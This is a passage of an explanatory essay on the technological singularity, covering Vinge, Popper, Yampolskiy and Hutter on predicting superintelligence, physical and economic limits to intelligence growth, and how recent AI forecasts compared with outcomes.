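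Vinge still gave dates. He forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the previous thirty. Vinge therefore added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop he cites, most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, but his 2030 limit is still four years away.

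A person can consistently predict when an event will happen and hold that its consequences are unknowable. Similarly, according to Fisher and Severini, Vinge was more certain in 1983 that the singularity would happen than he was about the technical process that would cause it.

Vinge did not keep strictly to his own rule that the consequences cannot be foreseen. His 1993 essay describes minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. The economist Robin Hanson later invited 34 people to comment on the concept (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*), and Vinge took part in the email debate that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He admitted there that he liked to speculate about the post-human world though he had no business doing so. He also softened his claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress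 "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Hanson replied that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that what follows cannot be foreseen. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that a change too strange for writers to imagine may not stand out in other measurements. If human beings dissolved into a pool of shared thinking abilities, novelists would not know how to depict the result, but an economist might record only a modest rise in output.

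### Popper and the growth of knowledge

A more general argument against foresight comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who had no interest in superhuman machines. His target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course, and he had Marxism particularly in mind. The argument, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, has three main steps:

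1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover in the future.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history, so far as it depends on those discoveries.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Someone in 1930 who could describe exactly how a transistor works would already have invented it, so the description would have been a discovery rather than a prediction. Popper held that no predictor, human or mechanical, can obtain its own future results early, because once it has them they are present results.

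In the preface to his 1957 book, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper wrote that his argument does not rule out every social prediction. An economist can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Popper objected to unconditional prophecies about society. Astronomers can make such prophecies about eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, whereas modern society is neither.

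The argument also applies more to the content of a discovery than to whether someone will make it. The planners of the Human Genome Project could not write down the human DNA sequence in advance, but they could forecast that scientists would know it within fifteen years because they already knew a method that would work. The date of a discovery is much harder to predict when no such method is known.

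Popper's argument can therefore count against Vinge's date as well as his readers' guesses about the aftermath. Vinge expected the software for superhuman intelligence to take many false starts. If it needed an idea that nobody had yet had, a trend in hardware could not show when someone would have it. The argument applies less to Kurzweil's price curve, since he extrapolates a quantity and does not try to describe the inventions behind it. But Popper also objected to extrapolation, because a trend is not a law and may stop when the conditions behind it change. The hyperbola for world population failed in this way when people began to have smaller families.

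The argument applied as much in 1800 as it does now. It is not specific to the singularity and gives no reason to expect forecasting to fail suddenly. It does suggest how the period people can forecast could shrink. If AI packed ten years' worth of discoveries into one, a forecast for the following year would involve about as many unknown discoveries as a ten-year forecast does today. Forecasts would get worse gradually as research sped up, and people would still predict the next month fairly well after they had given up on predicting the next decade.

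Popper's second step also applies only to predicting one's own discoveries. An outsider that worked faster than human scientists could in principle foresee their discoveries by making them first. So a superintelligence might be able to predict people's discoveries even though people could not predict its discoveries.

### What a less intelligent agent cannot predict

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof of the second half of that asymmetry. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, sets out to show that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its ultimate goals. He argues by contradiction:

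1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

If the proof works, it shows that the person must be wrong about some decisions, but not how many, which ones, or how much they matter. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict much better than chance. Someone who correctly predicts 99 percent of a chess program's moves, with errors at random, will still miss at least one move in about a third of 40-move games. That move might decide the game or make no difference.

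The claim that predicting a machine requires equal intelligence also needs qualification. A person who takes a year to work out a decision that the machine made in a second is not its equal, and has the answer too late to use it as a prediction. With weak superhumanity, then, people might fail to foresee events but still be able to reconstruct them afterwards. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagines people recording a society of fast software minds and studying it in slow motion, falling further behind as they do. They could follow the recording only if human intelligence were already close to the maximum, which he thinks unlikely.

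Yampolskiy's proof does not establish his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. People can sometimes rule out a class of actions without knowing which of the remaining ones a system will take. For example, programmers can guarantee that a chess engine will make a legal move even if they can't predict which one it will choose. Guaranteeing that an AI will act harmlessly in the world is more difficult, because harmless actions are harder to define than legal chess moves.

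Unpredictability is also poor evidence of superior intelligence. As Yampolskiy notes, a system less capable than a person overall may still be unpredictable if it searches possibilities that people tend to ignore.

### Predicting the result without the steps

Yudkowsky accepts that people cannot predict a smarter agent's exact actions, but he denies that this makes the future absolutely unpredictable. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know its moves in advance, but they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

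Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As a program becomes more capable, observers grow less confident about its individual actions and more confident about the final outcome.

LessWrong illustrates the point with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. An observer with no insight could assign 5 percent to each of twenty moves. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about both players on any single turn, but different expectations about the whole game, since a strong player will beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue.

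When RandomBlue makes a move that looks bad, the observer assumes that the lottery produced a bad move, but when Deep Blue makes one, the observer suspects that it is better than it looks. This knowledge about Deep Blue does not appear in the list of probabilities for its next move. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the result of the game from the moves, but a human observer has to know it in some other way, such as from how the program works or how often it has won.

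The pattern does not hold in very simple games. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can surprise an expert by playing it better.

People facing posthumans are often compared to insects facing people. In a related argument, Hal Finney used this comparison to argue that people might be able to predict posthumans crudely, at the level of detail that people can grasp. Butterflies know nothing about human society, but they treat people as large animals and avoid them, which is usually right. Lice and cockroaches have lived off people for millennia. The comparison is less comforting than he suggests, because a cockroach's instincts usually serve it well but could not warn it about insecticide.

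### When nobody knows the goals

Deep Blue is an easy case because its goal is known. If nobody knew whether a brilliant chess engine was playing to win or to lose, its opponent should expect a one-sided game but could not predict the winner. Without a known goal, we can predict only that a very capable agent will probably achieve whatever its goal is.

In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Nick Bostrom argued that people will create the first superintelligences and should be able to influence their values. Because such beings could reshape the world as they liked, a forecaster could predict the result by working out what values their creators will have. This method assumes that the creators succeed in building in the values they intend, and that those values are definite enough to predict from. A goal such as making the world better is not, because many different worlds would satisfy it.

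Other replies try to predict what an agent will do without knowing its final goal. In an example from LessWrong, people find a huge alien machine. They might recognise that its metal pipes hold a stable shape and its superconducting cables carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. The example relies on what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the principle that agents with very different goals need many of the same means, such as energy. This principle supports a prediction that a superintelligence will collect and distribute energy, but not a prediction of what it will use the energy for, which is what most people would want to know. The people in the example also have an easier task than forecasters, because the machine they are examining already exists.

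Michael Nielsen, a physicist whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thought that forecasters could at least exclude some futures using the laws of physics, which hold whatever anyone wants. Ordinary chemical reactions, for example, will not turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. This is the most dependable of the replies, but it excludes little that matters to forecasters, since almost everything people care about happens well within physical limits. It also assumes that present theories are correct where they matter, and people in the tenth century could not have listed what would be possible in the twentieth.

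Competition may make more detailed predictions possible. Hutter considers a society of many software agents that start with all sorts of goals and share limited computing power. Those that happen to want more computing power will tend to get it and spread, while the others dwindle. Before long most of the survivors will be competing for resources, and a forecaster can predict this without knowing the agents' original goals.

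But selection requires several agents. Hutter grants that a world with a single mind, or with a government strong enough to suppress rivals, could be quite different and more peaceful. Bostrom suspected there would not be several independent competitors. A forecaster who relies on competition therefore has to know first whether one system will dominate, and cannot use the argument from competition to find out.

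Hutter also doubts that outsiders could follow such a society even if they had predicted its general character. Its members would have good reason to compress their information to save memory. Perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, because any remaining pattern could be compressed further. Outsiders might be able to measure the society's energy use and little else.

### A result that people could check but had not found

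A case from July 2026 shows that failing to foresee a result is different from failing to check or understand it. The Jacobian conjecture was a well-known problem about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, someone who knows the approximate input can work out the exact input from the output. According to the conjecture, they could always do this even without knowing the approximate input.

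Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual social-media post that the conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had found a counterexample with the company's language model Fable. It turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

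The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input cannot be recovered from the output. A reader can confirm this with school arithmetic, though checking the determinant takes slightly longer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map with a computer proof assistant in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

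Finding the map was far harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog *What's new*, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that about 1,300 terms in the determinant have to cancel for a map of this size. Three general polynomials of the same degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

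Partial understanding came soon afterwards. Within a day or so, Tao had written up a version of a geometric explanation that starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression, so the product alone does not determine which one it was. Someone who already knows roughly what the two original expressions were can identify it. The counterexample behaves the same way, in that it can be undone nearby but not overall. Tao could confirm by calculation, but not fully explain, the step in which a curved surface turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, instead explains which terms appear in the map and leaves its coefficients as an open problem.

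The episode fits Popper's argument well. Nobody could have predicted this map without already having it, although someone could have predicted that AI would soon settle some famous problem. It fits the Deep Blue example less well. Skill can win a chess game, but it cannot change whether a conjecture is true, so someone confident in Fable's ability still could not have predicted whether the conjecture was true.

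It also counts against treating every unforeseeable result as incomprehensible. Mathematicians absorbed this one within days and did not have to discard their models. But Fable is not a superintelligence, and the problem was unusually favourable, because a single counterexample is enough to refute a general statement and this one fits on three lines. A proof that the conjecture was true might have run to thousands of pages that a computer could check but no person could follow. An economic policy or the design of a new AI system may have no such check, and people would have to judge it by its consequences.

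## The view that limits will bound it

Even a future that nobody can foresee must obey the laws of physics. Modis inferred a levelling-off from the shape of past growth, but one can also look for limits that would cause it. A limit could cap how capable machines become, how quickly they get there, or what they can achieve with their intelligence. For example, machines might have to wait months for a factory while still far below the highest possible level of capability, and even at that level they might fail to predict next month's weather.

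### How much computing physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information, the smallest unit a computer stores, always releases a minimum amount of heat:

Minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. A current AI chip uses very roughly 5 × 10^−13 joules for each arithmetic operation, enough to erase about 170 million bits at that minimum. If an operation has to erase about a thousand bits, chips could become some 170,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure, so a "reversible" computer, which keeps enough information to undo every step, could in principle use less energy.

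Another physicist, Seth Lloyd, calculated a far more distant limit in 2000. Quantum mechanics restricts how fast a system with energy E can move from one distinct state to another:

Maximum operations per second = 2E/(πħ)

Lloyd's limit on computing speed is 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is the computer's energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. A current AI chip performs about 10^15. To reach the limit, engineers would have to turn the whole kilogram into energy and control the resulting fireball, so it is an upper bound rather than a practical goal.

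The table shows how long growth would take to use up different amounts of room to grow. The slower pace is Genewein and colleagues' estimate of how fast computing power per dollar improves. It is also close to the long-run trend in energy efficiency that Walsh cites, a doubling every 19 months.

| Room left | Doublings | Years at one doubling every nine months | Years at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
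| 10^5 (roughly Landauer's limit) | 17 | 12 | 28 |
| 10^10 | 33 | 25 | 57 |
| 10^36 (roughly Lloyd's limit) | 120 | 90 | 204 |

These estimates are crude, but an error of a factor of ten moves the dates in the faster column by only two and a half years. The physical bound is far above present capability, and the millionfold or billionfold increases Kurzweil has in mind would fit within ten orders of magnitude. Exponential growth would still reach the bound fairly soon, because it quickly uses up any fixed amount of room. Physics therefore rules out infinite growth, and exponential growth that lasts for many centuries, but it allows a singularity as Good, Vinge or Kurzweil describe it. Hutter similarly argues that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would change the world so much that he considers the result a reasonable approximation to a true singularity.

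Landauer's and Lloyd's limits restrict how much computers can improve, but not how many can be built. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which ever more matter becomes computers of the same quality. An outward explosion stops when the matter runs out. Ord adds that growth beyond the solar system could be at most cubic over time. Nothing travels faster than light, so in twice the time expansion can reach at most twice as far, which gives access to at most eight times the volume.

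Recent growth in AI computing power has come mostly from higher spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.5. Money will limit this growth long before physics does. If spending began at a trillion dollars a year and kept growing at that rate, it would exceed the output of the world economy within six years.

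### Nearer ceilings

Ord lists several limits that AI could reach well before the physical ones. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make far worse use of that chip than some other algorithm would. Progress could stop at either limit until someone invented a different kind of computer or AI.

Training data may be another limit. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can make more data by attempting tasks and learning from the results, which works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists. He also notes that the available data leave out much that people can't easily put into words.

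A system could also become so large and complicated that it was too hard to improve. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and neither would have to come close to perfect reasoning. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if large groups of AI systems are counted. These limits are good reasons to expect an S-curve, but nobody has measured how high any of them is, so they are little help in predicting when progress will slow.

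### A minimum time for each round

Ord's theorem allows a finite-time singularity only if the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter quickly enough, but he expects them to reach a minimum length eventually. Suppose that each AI system is twice as capable as the one before and takes half as long to build, starting with a year. The rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and capability becomes infinite at 24 months. Now suppose that training and testing a system always takes at least a month:

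| Months | Capability with no minimum | Capability with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | infinite | 32 |
| 30 | no value | 2,048 |
| 36 | no value | 131,072 |

Once the rounds stop getting shorter, capability doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth. A year after the supposed singularity, capability has reached 131,072 times its starting value, but it remains finite at every date. If each round added a fixed amount instead of doubling capability, growth would eventually become linear.

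Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through these phases:

- Phase 0: human researchers keep capability growing exponentially.
- Phase 1: AI does more of the research, the rounds get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential.
- Phase 2: the rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but at machine speed.
- Phase 3: capability approaches a ceiling and levels off, completing an S-curve.

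A hyperbola might fit Phase 1 very well and still predict a date for an infinity that never occurs. The minimum length matters more to people living through the process than the absence of an infinity. If the minimum in the example above were a year, capability would have grown only eightfold after three years.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software alone could drive an explosion, which would not have to wait for new chip factories. The outcome then depends on how well extra AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a simple version where labour L and computing power C count equally, the speed of research is:

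Speed = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose labour and computing power both start at 1, and labour is then multiplied by a million while computing power stays the same. If σ is 0.5, research speed less than doubles, because the researchers spend their time waiting for experiments. If σ is 2, research becomes about 250,000 times faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ to be above the dividing line of 1 in its baseline model, but below 1 in a second model that allows for the need to run experiments at the scale of the leading AI systems. The data do not yet show whether a shortage of computing power would stop a software explosion.

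### Why the economy may grow more slowly than AI

Thorstad's point that the parts of a process nobody can speed up come to dominate the total time also applies to the economy. *AI anxiety*, a February 2026 newsletter essay, describes the Baumol effect. When technology makes some things cheap, people spend more of their income on services that still take up someone's time, such as health care and education. These slow sectors then make up more of the economy and hold down its average growth. The essay also cites the economist Charles Jones, who compares the economy to a system of pipes in which the narrowest one determines the flow.

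*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise total output by only 20 percent, because those sectors make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies. Even that gain would require people to want twice as much law and banking. If they wanted everything in the same proportions as before, workers would move to other sectors and output would rise by about 11 percent. If AI did all the work in those three sectors for nothing, the gain would still be only 25 percent.

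The figure of 20 percent is the weak point. If AI and robots could do 90 percent of all work, the same calculation would allow a tenfold increase. The article assumes that AI will have little effect on care, construction and hospitality, which is much more likely to be true in 2026 than in 2046.

New ideas may also become harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Teresa Fort and colleagues question this finding in newer work described in EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Using more than four decades of data on American firms, they studied separately how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth. If research produces ideas as readily as before and growth slowed for some other reason,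 adding millions of AI systems doing research would produce many more ideas without removing whatever holds firms back.

The Australian economist John Quiggin responded to an October 2026 discussion of AI and growth between the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). He thought he had already sketched the relevant analysis in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he reposted. He returned to the argument a month later in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). The argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper.

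If the price of computing halves and people buy exactly twice as much, the elasticity is 1 and total spending stays the same. Ten halvings cut the price to about a thousandth of the original. Over that period, spending would fall to a thirty-second of its starting level if the elasticity were 0.5, but would grow 32-fold if it were 1.5, and computing would be taking over the economy. Quiggin notes that the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. He expects superintelligent agents, if they arrive, to push the share up until AI takes over the economy. Otherwise, he expects AI to transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave many others almost unchanged, and investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres. In November he found the second outcome slightly more plausible, but wrote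 that nobody could tell for sure.

Imas is also sceptical of an intelligence explosion. The economics writer Noah Smith reports in his November 2026 essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Imas and Luis Garicano found that AI progress has sped up but that each further unit of progress takes more resources. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

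Opponents of this view reply that the bottlenecks exist only while people still do the slow work. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate under a wide range of assumptions. Growth has also sped up before. Hutter cites Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thinks another such jump could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week.

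The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Trammell and Korinek add that automating research might not be enough to transform growth. An AI that could do all research but not care for patients or lay bricks would therefore fit both their results and the sceptics'. The two sides disagree mainly about whether and how soon machines will also take over physical and personal work.

### Walsh's arguments ten years on

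In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he did not expect runaway growth in their intelligence. One of his reasons is diminishing returns, since gains that keep halving add up to a limited total. The problems may also grow harder more quickly than the machines improve. Walsh calls this the "complexity brake", a term from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding nature demands more specialised knowledge than the one before.

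Mathematics has shown little sign of such a brake lately, because AI has improved faster than the remaining problems have become harder. The newsletter *AI #189* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of computing on each. *AI #196* reports that in November Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

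The same may not be true of research on AI itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself. He argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner, but quickly stops helping with harder ones. Naam admits that the data are limited and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. This evidence indicates that returns are diminishing, but progress has not yet reached a visible limit.

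Another argument, which Walsh considered one of his strongest, was that getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving. Systems that had learned to recognise speech, for example, had not improved their own learning algorithm. That was true in 2016, but programming is now one of the tasks that AI does best, and it is a large part of AI research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company adopted. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two, and that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic commissioned the study and withheld the most useful evidence from publication, so the exact share is uncertain. Even a much smaller share would show that skill at a task can now contribute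 to making better AI, though not that this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

Walsh's argument from computational complexity has the firmest mathematical basis. If solving a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, and today's computers can handle n = 50, then computers ten billion times as fast could handle only n = 83. If the problem took n! steps, as when a program tries every order in which to visit n cities, the same speedup would raise the limit only from n = 20 to n = 27. For some other problems, such as deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm always works.

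Some of these limits are conjectures, however. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method for checking whether a long list of simple constraints can all hold at once needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of this hypothesis among recent AI results. If the number of steps for n variables were 2^√n, for example, the ten-billion-fold improvement would raise the number of variables that can be handled from 2,500 to about 6,900.

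Walsh also concedes that complexity results mostly concern the worst cases. Finding proofs is intractable in general, but an automated theorem prover still proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996. Complexity theory guarantees that a superintelligence would fail at some problems, but it does not show that those are the problems people care about.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work, either. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), Hanson suggests that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and coding because computers can easily check the results, and he sees much less progress in most other jobs. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reported in July that daily life and economic growth had changed little despite AI's mathematical results. This may be because intelligence has diminishing returns or because institutions take time to use it, and a few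 months of little change isn't enough to tell which.

### Hutter on the top of the scale

Hutter asks whether intelligence has a maximum. It does in noughts and crosses, because nobody can beat perfect play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no practical computer can search every possible game to find it, so players can only get closer to it. Hutter and Shane Legg defined a general measure of intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The score runs from 0 to 1. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it.

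A maximum score appears to rule out an infinite intelligence explosion. A different scale could make the measure infinite again, just as the mean time between failures becomes infinite when a system stops failing. But Hutter thinks the original scale describes chess better, since a program that moves from 0.998 to 0.999 has improved only slightly. Even so, a tiny advantage might decide who wins everything in a competitive world.

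A maximum level of intelligence matters to people mainly if they are already close to it. Hutter doubts that they are, but in 2012 he could not rule it out. The recent proofs make it harder to believe that people are near the maximum, at least in mathematics, where AI has quickly solved problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The proofs do not show how far above human ability the maximum is.

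### Speed from inside and outside

Hutter also asks who would notice if everything sped up. He considers a society of software minds in a simulated world. If their computer became a thousand times faster, their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together, and they would notice nothing unless they looked outside, where people would seem to have slowed almost to a halt. If the computer's speed approached infinity as a fixed date neared, the minds could live through an endless future before that date, while people outside would soon be unable to follow events. Neither group would necessarily experience an explosion of intelligence.

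AI has not yet become impossible to follow in this way, and at least for now it can also help people catch up. The first computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines, far more than anyone could study, but *AI #196* reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

Today's AI systems also differ from Hutter's simulated society because the world they study does not speed up with them. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that AI already works at about ten times human speed. To a researcher thinking a thousand times as fast as a person, a one-day experiment would seem to last almost three years. Hutter notes that such an agent can think longer about each observation but has fewer of them.

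Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quantifies the resulting limit. In the model, an agent chooses the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. Each test takes the same time whichever agent chooses it. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of a productive test is β + (1 − β)r. Even when almost all hypotheses are useless, a perfect agent (β = 1) is therefore at most ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1. In simulations, the perfect agent needed about 9 units of time to finish when tests were quick, as in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

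The tenfold cap comes from the choice of 0.1. If human scientists in a difficult field recognised the best hypothesis only once in a thousand tries, the cap would be a thousandfold. The model also leaves out the possibility that a more intelligent agent might design shorter experiments or run many at once. The claim that progress depends on test time is more convincing. It allows for very rapid progress in mathematics and software, but much less in fields where people have to wait for something to grow, wear out or fall ill.

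### Adding a year of life every year

Ageing is such a field, and it matters especially to transhumanists. In 2024 Kurzweil forecast that medicine would reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, when each passing year would add at least another year to expected life. In a simple countdown, a person who has 20 years left and gains 0.2 years annually reaches zero after 25 years. With an annual gain of 0.9 years the countdown lasts 200 years, and with a gain of 1 year it never ends.

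Recent gains in life expectancy are far below that threshold. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), by S. Jay Olshansky and three co-authors, examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. Gains had slowed, in most of these places to below 0.2 years per year. Kurzweil's forecast therefore needs at least a fivefold acceleration within a decade. The four researchers thought it unlikely that more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men would reach 100 unless medicine could slow ageing itself.

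In a 2025 study of 23 rich countries, José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas came to a similar conclusion after grouping people by year of birth. They forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 would live to 100 on average.

Both studies extrapolate from past medicine, so a drug that slowed ageing could prove them wrong, just as smaller families disproved the hyperbolic forecast of world population. AI might help find such a drug. The Korea Times article, though pessimistic about growth, predicts that some of AI's earliest benefits will come from better treatment of chronic disease and faster drug discovery. Genewein and colleagues caution that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing.

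Kurzweil's date is harder to defend than the possibility. Better treatment of one disease adds little to lifespan in old age, because people who survive it soon face others, so his prediction depends on treatments that act on ageing as a whole. Greater intelligence can't easily shorten the time needed to test them. A drug that entered trials in 2027 would have at most five years of results by 2032, enough to show whether fewer patients had died but not whether they would live decades longer.

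## What forecasts and measurements of AI say about timing

Kurzweil's forecast for ageing depends partly on when AI can do most of the research, and many other singularity forecasts depend on a similar date. People have been predicting such dates since the 1950s, so there is a long record to check. Researchers have also begun to measure how much AI contributes to building better AI, the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion.

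### Forecasts before 2025

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Experts chose much the same dates as non-experts, and recent predictions looked like the ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau claim that people choose dates just within their own lifetimes. Many dates fell well before or after the end of the forecaster's expected life, which counts against the claim.

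The problem with surveys of researchers is that the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked others about every occupation instead of every task, and the median answer was a 50 percent chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

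In the previous year's survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the medians moved 13 and 48 years earlier. These shifts were smaller than the difference caused by the wording, so neither median is a reliable guide to when the event will happen.

### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Forecasts of specific measurements a year or two ahead are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, expecting within six months what usually took six to 18.

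| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
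| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics, where the median forecast from more than a thousand researchers was 28 years too late. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent.

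*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, was one of the most accurate forecasts, though many readers thought it extreme. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed the scenario described. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On many tests, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent, a forecaster who adds two points for each later step will expect 10 percent after three more steps, while repeated doubling would give 32 percent.

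For decades, forecasters mostly overestimated AI, so these results don't show that people always underestimate it. All the measures in the table also cover the same short period, so a single general speed-up could account for most of the misses.

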